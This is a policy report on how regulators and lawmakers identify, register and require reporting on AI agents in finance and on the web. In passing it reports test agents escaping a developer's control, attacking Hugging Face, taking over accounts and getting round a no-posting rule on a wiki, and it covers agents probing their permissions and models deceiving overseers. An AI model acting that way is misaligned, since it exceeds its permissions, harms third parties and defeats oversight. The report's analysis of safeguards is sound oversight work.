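Several of the lawmakers' questions concern the brokers. The lawmakers ask whether the SEC approved agentic trading in advance or exempted any company. They also ask whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and whether the SEC requires safeguards such as limits on funds and order sizes, approval of trades, or transaction logs.

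The lawmakers also ask about the AI companies, which the letter describes as having operated largely outside securities regulation. They want to know when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, what liability developers bear, and whether developers must act in the customer's best interest. Lawyers writing on LexBlog note that the legal definition of a broker is broad, but that nobody has settled how it applies to a company that connects an autonomous system to the market.

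The remaining questions are about whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress and what it has studied, including herding and the danger that agents will act on rumours, invented facts or instructions planted by an attacker. The letter also urges the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal, by then withdrawn, on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software.

The lawmakers sent the SEC 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. The SEC is not known to have published any. The lawmakers did not ask whether the SEC can identify agents' trades in its own data, though their question about transaction logs comes close. Without that ability, the SEC could study herding only in theory, and it would learn of most mistakes by agents only when a customer complained.

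The evidence for handling such a complaint depends on where the agent runs. Finder's *What happens to your money* compares the products brokers introduced in 2026 and finds that all of them put the risk of an agent's decisions on the customer. Public, a rival of Robinhood, keeps every action inside its own system and requires the customer to approve each agent before it starts, so its records should contain both the instruction and the trade. Finder says Robinhood's support staff can also compare the instruction with what the agent did, but with an outside agent they would presumably need the customer or the AI company to supply the original conversation.

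### How many financial firms let agents trade?

Banks and investment firms run their own AI agents, in addition to those their customers use. The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct and UK markets. Legal 500 reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

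That is about 84 firms with agents and two with broadly autonomous ones. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses. So at most ten firms expected to let agents do these things.

The survey relies on firms' own answers and covers only those that took part. A count of firms also doesn't show how many AI systems each one uses. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten largest users accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, so two firms could be running a handful of autonomous agents or a great many. The survey would not count a customer's agent, because the firm has not deployed it.

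Surveys elsewhere give different figures. Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30% of the institutions it surveyed used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, with some of the use related to trading, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, quoted by TechCentral (2026), found "active agentic adoption" at 52% of respondents, but more than half of those were only running pilots. The surveys covered different kinds of firms and used different wording, so they do not show that British firms are ahead.

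Large trading firms seem similarly cautious. Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese account of the UK survey, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI agents to make autonomous trading decisions. It also cites Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street, who described agents looking for ways around their permissions as a serious security problem. A firm that bans autonomous trading therefore still needs a way to check that its agents comply. According to the same account, the survey found the fewest controls in the treatment of customers and markets, which includes preventing price manipulation.

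Firms may also know little about the AI systems they buy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important. For those systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts, and only 24% said they understood the systems in depth. If a regulator asked such a firm why its agent had made a trade, the firm might have to ask the supplier.

International guidance is aimed at this group of agents. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators in 24 countries and jurisdictions, proposed 12 practices for financial institutions. Four cover the governance of AI across a firm, six cover its development and use, and two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. The FSB (2026) said it did not intend them as an international standard. The draft proposed limits on what agents can do and human approval for risky actions, such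 as transactions above a certain size.

The final version appeared on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval. It drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

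Approval triggers could produce useful evidence, since a firm that follows the guidance would have a log of the trades a person approved, and any trade missing from it would be one nobody approved. But the guidance is not binding, and it is for institutions, not customers who use their own agents. US banking regulators left a similar gap in their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, which excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*).

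### The regulators' own tools

Better records are useful only if somebody examines them. The FCA receives about a billion rows of market data a day. If software flagged one row in a million as suspicious, staff would still have about 1,000 alerts a day to review.

The FCA plans to respond by using AI agents itself. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of how AI could change retail finance, recommended that the FCA build a supervisory system that uses AI agents. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such tool, a "market first responder" that the FCA will use to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has presented it as a way to tackle market abuse faster. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reported in October that the FCA was still developing the tool,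 so there are no results to judge.

The FCA's agent may well detect unusual trading sooner than people would, but it would work from transaction reports with the same gaps. If no field records that a customer's agent chose a trade, the FCA's agent can only guess from behaviour, and it would face the same problem of false alarms as a website that tries to recognise agents by how they click. The FCA also plans to work with AI companies and other regulators on a framework for agentic finance that covers agents' identity and authority, which might eventually fill some of the gaps.

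Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI at present. He acknowledged that the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what a regulator may supervise, might eventually have to move. AI tools that give general information instead of a personal recommendation are currently outside it. Many people use them before they trade. According to The Paypers, 80% of less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have turned to AI for help. If they follow a chatbot's suggestion and enter the order themselves, no trading record will show that AI was involved, and no agent has acted in the sense used here.

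PYMNTS's *CFTC Deploys AI Tools to Modernize Market Surveillance* reports that the CFTC has cut more than a fifth of its workforce and that its chairman, Michael Selig, says AI and automation can make up the difference. The agency is building a tool to check registration applications for blanks and obvious errors, and others to monitor trading. Some of its surveillance tools already help staff interpret trades.

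Software can plausibly take over checking forms, but investigating an agent may require the CFTC to obtain records from a broker, an AI company and a cloud host, and then question the people involved. A tool that finds more suspicious trades adds to this work. Selig may be right about the total workload, but the CFTC would need to show how many alerts its remaining staff follow up.

### Markets without a broker

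All of these records depend on a broker that knows its customer. On a decentralised exchange such as Uniswap, people swap cryptocurrencies through programs on a blockchain, and a wallet can trade without a brokerage account. Anyone, including regulators, can see each completed swap almost at once, but the record identifies only the wallet. Regulators can trace a trade to a customer through the Consolidated Audit Trail, although it is slower and closed to the public.

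Some crypto trading, however, goes through Coinbase, a conventional company that checks its customers' identities. Coinbase introduced a connection for AI agents on 11 June. The connection puts the agent in a separate sub-account, and the customer sets limits on capital and trade size. An investigator could question Coinbase much as the SEC could question Robinhood.

A public ledger explains little by itself, as an accident in February shows. Finder describes an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee had set up with $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Within three days, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip and mistakenly sent everything it held, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. People knew an AI had made the error because the bot publicly presented itself as one. If the agent had been undeclared, the same transfer would have looked like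 a gift, a payment or a theft.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections, include both kinds of venue. Kalshi is an exchange under CFTC supervision and checks its customers' identities. Polymarket's international site was built around cryptocurrency wallets. Its completed trades settle on a public blockchain, but the company matches orders on its own computers, so an order that a trader places and quickly cancels does not appear there. Investigators often need records of cancelled orders to recognise a trader who is faking demand, and on such a site they would have to get them from the company, which may be outside their jurisdiction.

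Automated programs are common on decentralised exchanges and prediction markets, and attempts to count them usually rely on speed, trading volume and round-the-clock activity. These signs can distinguish a program from a person, but not an AI agent from the simple scripts that have traded on these markets for years. An agent that makes one considered bet a day would probably be mistaken for a person.

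The two kinds of market may also become harder to separate. Robinhood's agents traded stocks at first, then options and cryptocurrency within months. According to the House letter, event contracts and futures will probably come next, which would put many more agents' trades under CFTC supervision.

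## Would identity credentials and compulsory registration reveal hidden agents?

Regulators must infer which trades come from AI agents because most agents don't have to identify themselves. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed changing that with credentials and registers. An agent credential is a cryptographically signed statement of what an agent is and who is responsible for it. A register is an official or shared list of agents and who is responsible for each one. A website can check a credential in a fraction of a second, but it may still need a register to learn who holds the key that signed it.

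### Signing a web request

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that lets programs identify themselves to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the September version. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

Suppose an invented company called Acme Travel runs an agent that compares hotel prices. The agent proves its connection to Acme as follows:

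1. Acme creates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page from a hotel's website, its software uses the private key to sign a few details of the request. These include the hotel's web address, the time, and an expiry time that should be no more than 24 hours away.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with the address where Acme publishes its public key.
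4. The hotel's website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A signature made with any other private key fails.
5. If someone steals the private key, Acme publishes a new public key and removes the old one. Acme's address stays the same, so the hotel still recognises it.

A cryptographic signature is much better evidence of identity than a name the visitor chooses. Anyone could call an account "OpenAIResearcher" on DseWiki, but only someone holding one of OpenAI's private keys could sign as OpenAI.

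Cancelling a key can take time, however. Websites keep copies of public keys to avoid fetching them for every request. A hotel that updates its copies once a day could accept a stolen key for up to a day after Acme removes it. Only whoever controls Acme's web address can remove the key. If Acme's owner dies, the key stays valid until the address expires, and a self-funding agent could keep paying to renew it.

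Meunier and Major point out that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one web address and set up another. The protocol does not prevent this because, in their words, it "targets honest clients". A new address costs a few dollars, and its public record usually omits the owner's name.

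When a large company's agent signs its web requests, the signature identifies the company but not the customer using the agent. According to the online guide *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check such signatures. A hotel that receives a signed request can tell that it came from OpenAI's service, but an investigator would need OpenAI's records to find out which customer sent it.

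*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public card that describes an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A website owner could use the card to find out whom to contact. But the agent's operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator could fill it with false information.

Signed requests might have shortened the DseWiki episode considerably. If every edit had carried OpenAI's signature, the moderator could have known on the first evening whom to contact. But whether an escaped agent's requests are still signed depends on where the developer adds the signature. If a gateway signs everything that leaves the developer's network, an agent that gets round the gateway sends unsigned requests. If each agent holds a key, an escaped agent can still sign its requests, but it can also act anywhere in the developer's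 name.

### What payment networks and blockchains add

Card networks check more than an agent's signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses signed requests similar to those in Web Bot Auth, but Visa decides which agents to approve. A request can also include details that help a shop recognise the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number tied to the customer's permission. The customer's bank can cancel that number without waiting for thousands of shops to update their lists of keys.

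Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the customer authorised. The customer can approve an exact basket of goods or sign a general instruction for the agent to follow while the customer is away. A record of this kind could show whether a person approved a particular order, which trading records cannot show.

Identity credentials and registration schemes apply only to agents that use them. An agent that types its owner's card number into an ordinary checkout page looks like a human shopper.

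ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents be registered without a company's approval. Each agent has an entry in a public identity registry, and the entry links to a description of the agent and how to reach it. A second registry collects feedback from those who have dealt with the agent, and a third records checks on its work. Anyone can look up an agent's history, and no single website operator can erase it.

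However, an ERC-8004 entry belongs to a wallet, which doesn't require a legal name. An operator with a bad reputation can register a new entry for the price of a transaction, or create many fake customers to give an agent good reviews. An orphaned agent can keep its entry indefinitely. ERC-8004 makes it easier to recognise an agent that has appeared before, but finding its operator still depends on tracing the wallet's payments.

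### When one agent hands work to another

A single task may pass through many agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

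Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links each act to a person, from "thick" identification, which separates one AI actor from another so that the law can penalise the right one. They propose to do both with an "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name.

The human owner of an A-corp would give a master key to an AI manager, which would issue limited tokens to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or email provider would check the token before acting on a request, and the law would not treat an act without a valid token as the A-corp's. After an incident, investigators could trace the tokens back to the master key, the A-corp and its owner without having to decide whether copies of an agent count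 as one agent or several.

The thick part of the argument is that an agent needs money and computing to achieve anything, so an AI manager that could lose the company's assets has a reason to obey the law and choose its helpers carefully. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving the better-organised ones. This is a prediction about markets that don't exist yet, and it assumes that AIs respond to penalties much as firms do.

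Arbel and colleagues call the technology for this mature and compare it to the office chat service Slack, where staff have different permissions and a manager can cancel any of them. But Slack's permissions work inside one organisation's account, while the tokens in their story pass between several companies' systems. The individual parts may be mature, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no deployed standard for checking a chain of permissions that passes through several agents.

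Many organisations have not taken the first step of giving agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations had done so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. If five agents share a key, the logs show which key was used for a request but not which agent made it.

### What a register would list

Proposed registers differ in what they list and in who would have to consult them.

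| Design | What it lists | Where an entry leads | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corps | Companies run by AIs | A human owner | Banks and others dealing with the agent |
| China's identity layer | Individual agents | A verified person or organisation, through two agencies | Services that choose to require it |
| EU high-risk database | Types of AI system | The company that supplies the system | Regulators and the public |
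| US AI AGENT Act | Suppliers of agents | The supplier | Large platforms, if they wish |

An A-corp would have a unique number, which its agents would present in every dealing. Company ownership could also help with orphans, because a dead owner's shares pass to heirs, who could then decide what to do with the agent. But a company register does not always reveal who really owns a company. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their real owners to it. An A-corp register would need a stricter rule, or a hidden operator could register under a stranger's name.

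Arbel and colleagues would first offer limited liability to owners who sign up, but they argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough and that a legal requirement may eventually be wise. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Their register would attach machine-readable legal terms to each agent, and software would check those terms before the agent acts. They acknowledge that participants outside the system are one of its limits.

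A tiered register could save effort by requiring more information about riskier agents. It might require nothing for an agent that only reads public pages, a contact address for one that posts, and a verified owner for one that moves money. But an agent can move to a riskier activity without telling anyone. The agents on DseWiki were meant only to read the web, so a tier based on their intended use would have exempted them.

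The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to register high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, in a database. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Each entry describes a product, not each running copy, so a supplier makes one entry for a hiring tool even if 500 companies use it. Most agents that browse, post or trade are not high-risk systems under the Act, so they would not appear in the database at all.

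### China's identity layer

China has built the most ambitious of these systems. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national service that ties agents to verified people or organisations without revealing their identities to the businesses the agents deal with. The researchers work for organisations involved in the project. They report no results from real use because they wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026.

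A person first verifies their identity with a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police. The person then links each agent to a pseudonym by registering the agent's public key. The ministry knows who the person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center, a separate government body, knows which agents belong to which pseudonym but not whose pseudonym it is. A shop or website learns only that the agent belongs to a verified person.

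To identify the owner, an authority has to obtain both halves of the record, an arrangement that He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding". They acknowledge that the barrier is organisational and not mathematical, so a state that can give orders to both agencies can identify anyone. They argue in its defence that two separate orders leave a paper trail. The arrangement protects an owner well from a nosy website or a dishonest employee at one agency, but much less from the government.

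The system does not list all of China's agents. Services that don't need to hold anyone accountable can accept requests without proof of identity, and agents that work through a parent agent's connection inherit the parent's link to its owner. He and colleagues also warn about straw principals, people who lend their names to somebody else's agent, so that the record leads to them instead of the person in charge.

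He and colleagues argue that victims have a legal remedy only if an act can be reliably traced to a legal person. Monitoring an agent closely does not identify anyone to sue, damage to its reputation does not compensate the victim, and safeguards sometimes fail. The argument is a good one when a hidden operator commits fraud. But if an agent has escaped, the victim most urgently needs to reach someone who can stop it, and orders to two agencies could take days. A register could meet that need without revealing the owner's name by forwarding warnings, much as some websites let users write to a seller whose address they cannot see.

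### The American bills

The main proposal for an American register is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Warner's office released a draft on 29 June, and he introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

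Under the June draft, online platforms with more than 50 million monthly US customers or subscribers would have to let people use agents of their choice. Whoever supplies the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), even if they run it only for themselves. The FTC could remove suppliers from the register if they or their agents broke rules such as those on privacy, loyalty to the user and record-keeping.

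The checks could be light, because the draft lets the FTC accept self-attestation, in which a supplier declares that it meets the rules. The FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration, and the draft does not state whether agents may start work in the meantime. The draft allows platforms to refuse an unregistered supplier's agents but does not require them to.

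The list proposed in Warner's draft bill would usually name an agent's supplier, such as OpenAI, and not the customer giving the instructions, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes it as a way to establish human ownership. The platform would know the customer because the customer has to authorise the agent from an account. A small site like DseWiki would be outside the Act and would know neither the supplier nor the customer.

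The larger gap is that the introduced bill does not cover agents that control a user's own browser, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. It is written for agents that use a separate connection where a platform can recognise them, so an agent that logs in as its owner would never need to appear on the register. The omission is less surprising given the bill's purpose, which Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes as consumer protection and competition.

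The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September, takes another approach. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The standards would explain how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one without relying only on the seller's word, and withdraw an agent's access at any time.

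The bill creates no public register. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards. According to the article, they would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies seeking federal contracts to meet them. Sabin also notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. The standards could help a company like OpenAI notice its own agents on its own network, but they would do little to help the owners of outside websites that those agents visit.

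NIST has already started work on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April that NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for putting them into practice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an initiative on agent standards in February. Warner's draft would give NIST 180 days, which is tight for a problem the industry has not solved, to identify or write standards for limited permissions, checks of an agent's registration, immediate cancellation, and records of what agents do.

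Lawmakers could also require agents to identify themselves without creating a register. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid using a bot that hides its identity or purpose in ways likely to harm or burden a website. It would also forbid disguising a bot as a person in connection with generative AI. Each violation could cost up to $53,000. Representative Laurel Lee introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

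A large penalty could deter companies that are already publicly known, but the government has to find a hidden operator before it can penalize it. The bill also defines a bot very broadly, covering any software that accesses a website, including a "client" or "user agent", technical terms that can describe an ordinary web browser.

New York's legislature has passed a narrower bill, the *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), to protect news organisations. Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) reported in June that the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, which was unlikely to come before the November election.

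### Would people with something to hide register?

Someone willing to commit fraud can just as easily ignore a registration law, so a register that only listed names would mostly list people with nothing to hide. Registration can affect a hidden operator only if being unregistered makes it harder to get something the operator needs.

Suppose an operator, Dana, runs 50 agents that write fake hotel reviews for money. She rents a server, buys access to a model, opens 50 accounts on a review site and takes payment through a bank. At present, she may never have to disclose that she uses agents. Now suppose the cloud company, the model provider, the review site and the bank must all refuse unregistered agents.

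If Dana registers honestly, the review site can see that 50 reviewers belong to one person and remove them all. If she registers under a false or borrowed name, investigators have a record to start from and perhaps someone to question. If she does not register, she has to make 50 agents look like 50 people and keep all of those companies from noticing.

All this costs money, which matters most to agents with thin profits. The hypothetical agent in the earlier break-even example had a surplus of $10 a week, so it would run at a loss if its operator had to pay another $15 a week for a borrowed identity. A fraud that earns thousands of dollars a week could easily afford it.

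A register could also make detection more accurate by removing honest agents from the pool of suspects. On the website described earlier, undeclared agents make 10,000 of a million visits, and the detector flags 95% of agent visits and 1% of human visits. Suppose 9,000 of the agent visits come from honest operators who have never had to declare themselves, and 1,000 come from operators who are hiding.

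| | Before registration | After honest operators register |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding agents flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Honest agents flagged | 8,550 | 0 |
| People wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are hiding agents | 4.9% | 8.8% |

The chance that a flag correctly identifies a hidden agent nearly doubles. But more than nine in ten flags still fall on people, so the website could not justify blocking everyone it flags. The register helps an investigator decide where to look first, and it works much better alongside account or payment records than with behavioural signals alone.

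### Where refusal fails

Companies can require a credential from everyone who uses their official connection for agents, much as India requires identifiers for algorithmic stock orders. But they cannot enforce this requirement on an agent that acts through a human account unless they first recognise it as an agent, which is the problem the register was supposed to solve.

Registration fails in a different way when an agent uses someone else's credentials, because the agent passes the check but is linked to the wrong person. If the accounts that OpenAI's agents took over had belonged to registered owners, the agents would have looked registered, and an investigator would have contacted a victim of the takeover. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions limit this damage, since a thief can do far less with an hour's read access to one folder than with full access to an account. People may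 also rent out their registrations, as some already let criminals use their bank accounts.

Foreign services limit the reach of any national rule. If American cloud companies refuse unregistered agents, an operator can rent a server in a country without such a rule and pay in cryptocurrency, or run an open-weight model at home. Dana would still need the review site, though, so a platform's own rule can affect an agent that runs abroad. An agent that only posts on small forums might never use a service that checks.

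Even an accurate register may not alert anyone that an agent has escaped. If OpenAI had registered all its test agents, its staff would still have misjudged the warning signs. Registration would have helped later, when Hugging Face or the wiki's moderator wanted to know whom to contact, but only if the agents' requests included an identifier linked to the register entry.

Compulsory registration might reveal the most in the case of orphaned agents. If owners have to renew every year, a missed renewal is a sign that nobody is in charge. If owners died at random times during the year, an orphaned agent would keep a valid registration for about six months on average. Monthly renewal would cut that to about two weeks, but many living owners would miss a deadline. Renewal would also need a step that the agent cannot complete alone, such as a fresh identity check. Otherwise, an agent with access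 to its owner's email might renew its own registration for years.

No published evidence shows that a register has revealed an undeclared agent, and the most ambitious system has no published results. The arguments for registers therefore rest on comparisons with companies, bank accounts and cars. The comparison with cars is too favourable to registers, because police officers can see a missing number plate but website operators often cannot tell that a visitor is an agent.

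### Privacy, cost and the power to refuse

People have ordinary reasons not to disclose that an agent is theirs. Someone may use an agent to look for a new job, research an illness or compare divorce lawyers. If the agent had to give its owner's name to every website, it would reveal more than the owner does when browsing without an agent.

A website can still link an agent's requests to one another if the agent uses a pseudonym. He et al. describe a trade-off between tracing and privacy. An identity check once per session leaves few traces, while a signature on every message makes each act easy to attribute but also lets the service build a detailed history of the agent. A reasonable compromise would be to require strong proof of identity when an agent moves money or signs a contract, and none when it reads a public page.

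EFF, an American digital-rights group, joined a coalition of 18 civil society organisations in opposing New York's bill. They object that crawler operators would have to disclose their identity and purpose, and that news organisations could obtain subpoenas to identify the source of anonymous traffic without showing misconduct or injury. A court could require some evidence of harm before ordering anyone to reveal a name. Website owners can argue that they cannot prove misconduct by a visitor whose identity is hidden, but they could still produce server logs or unwanted posts, as DseWiki's moderator could have done within days.

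The burden of registration depends mainly on whether the law registers agents or their owners. If registering one agent cost $20 and took 15 minutes, an owner with 88 agents, the average on Moltbook, would pay $1,760 and spend 22 hours on forms. Large organisations would face an even bigger task, because one analysis cited by Otsuka and colleagues found 144 accounts for software and machines for every human account, although most of these non-human accounts do not belong to AI agents. If the law registered owners instead, each owner would pay $20 once and could issue tokens to any number of agents. Registering owners would also be more practical for agents that exist for only a few minutes.

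Registration also gives power to whoever can refuse an agent. Cloudflare already screens bots for many websites, and one of its engineers is helping to write the standard by which bots identify themselves. Google, which is developing its own agents, is also helping to write it. These companies have the expertise to write a workable standard, and anyone can read the draft. But a small developer with a valid key could still find its agent blocked from much of the web because a few companies don't recognise the developer's name.

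Platforms may also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent shopped on Amazon's site without identifying itself. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep customers looking at its advertisements. Both companies could be right, since an undeclared agent can be both a security problem and a competitor for a shop.

Warner's draft tries to limit this power. A large platform would have to give rival agents the same kind of access as its own agents, keep its fees in proportion to its costs, and explain to the FTC any decision to deny an agent access on security or privacy grounds. The agent's supplier would then have a proposed 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. These protections matter more if registration becomes compulsory, because a supplier that loses its registration could lose its customers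 on every large platform at once.

Banks and cloud companies are a better place to start identity checks than the whole web. Both already keep customer accounts, so they could record who is responsible for an agent without making every website visitor prove they are human. That would put fewer innocent people under suspicion, especially users of assistive software.

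## Who must be told when an agent leaves its developer's control?

A victim can use a register to find out whom to call, but somebody has to notice the agent first. Lawmakers wrote incident-reporting rules so that authorities would find out sooner. Most of these rules apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, and they cover fewer events than one might expect.

| Rules | Reportable event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
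|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | "Serious incident" | Developers that signed the code, to the same authorities | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware | None of its own |
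| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that one occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
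| FCA's plan in the UK | Significant AI failures and near misses | Financial firms, to the FCA | No AI-specific deadline yet | No AI-specific penalty yet |

Both American laws also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What counts as an incident

The EU defines a serious incident by its result. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system's malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

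- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, so a company must judge for itself when harm to property becomes serious.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadlines in days. Developers of general-purpose AI can sign it to show how they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report can be incomplete. The developer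 then updates it at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The five-day limit is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which does not mention cybersecurity. The code adopts that definition, so a developer could argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in also caused one of the listed harms.

A separate duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address general-purpose models.

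The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold for reporting. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its definition of a reportable incident requires actual harm. A developer must report a death or injury that results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

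SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. This applies only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's law uses the same standard for deception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

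New York's final amendments to the RAISE Act became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), but the Act did not apply to any of that summer's incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a 72-hour reporting deadline that starts with "a determination" that an incident has occurred. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* adds that a reasonable belief is enough, which makes it harder for a company to delay a report by never reaching a conclusion. The attorney general enforces the law, and victims cannot sue under it.

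Britain has no equivalent duty for AI developers. But on 19 October the FCA said that financial firms would have to report significant AI failures and near misses under rules that already cover other major incidents, according to Legal 500. If a bank's agent tried to make a large unauthorised payment and a spending limit stopped it, the bank might have to tell the FCA. The EU code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Under the code, developers include near misses only as supporting data when they report a serious incident, so the FCA's plan would go further, though only for financial firms.

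### Would a developer have to report the wiki?

In the DseWiki case, roughly speaking, a developer's agents posted thousands of messages on a stranger's website during an internal test. They got around a rule against posting, but they stole nothing, and the main damage was a volunteer's lost evenings.

| Possible duty | Triggered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report under the EU AI Act | Probably not | Unwanted pages are hardly serious harm to property |
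| Report a cybersecurity breach under the EU code | Probably not | Anyone may edit the site |
| Report under SB 53 | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and the link to a catastrophe is weak |
| Report under the RAISE Act | Probably not, even once it is in force | It uses the same deception test |
| Report to the FCA under its plan | No | The agents were not part of a financial firm's business |
| Tell the website's owner | No | SB 53 and the EU code require reports only to authorities |

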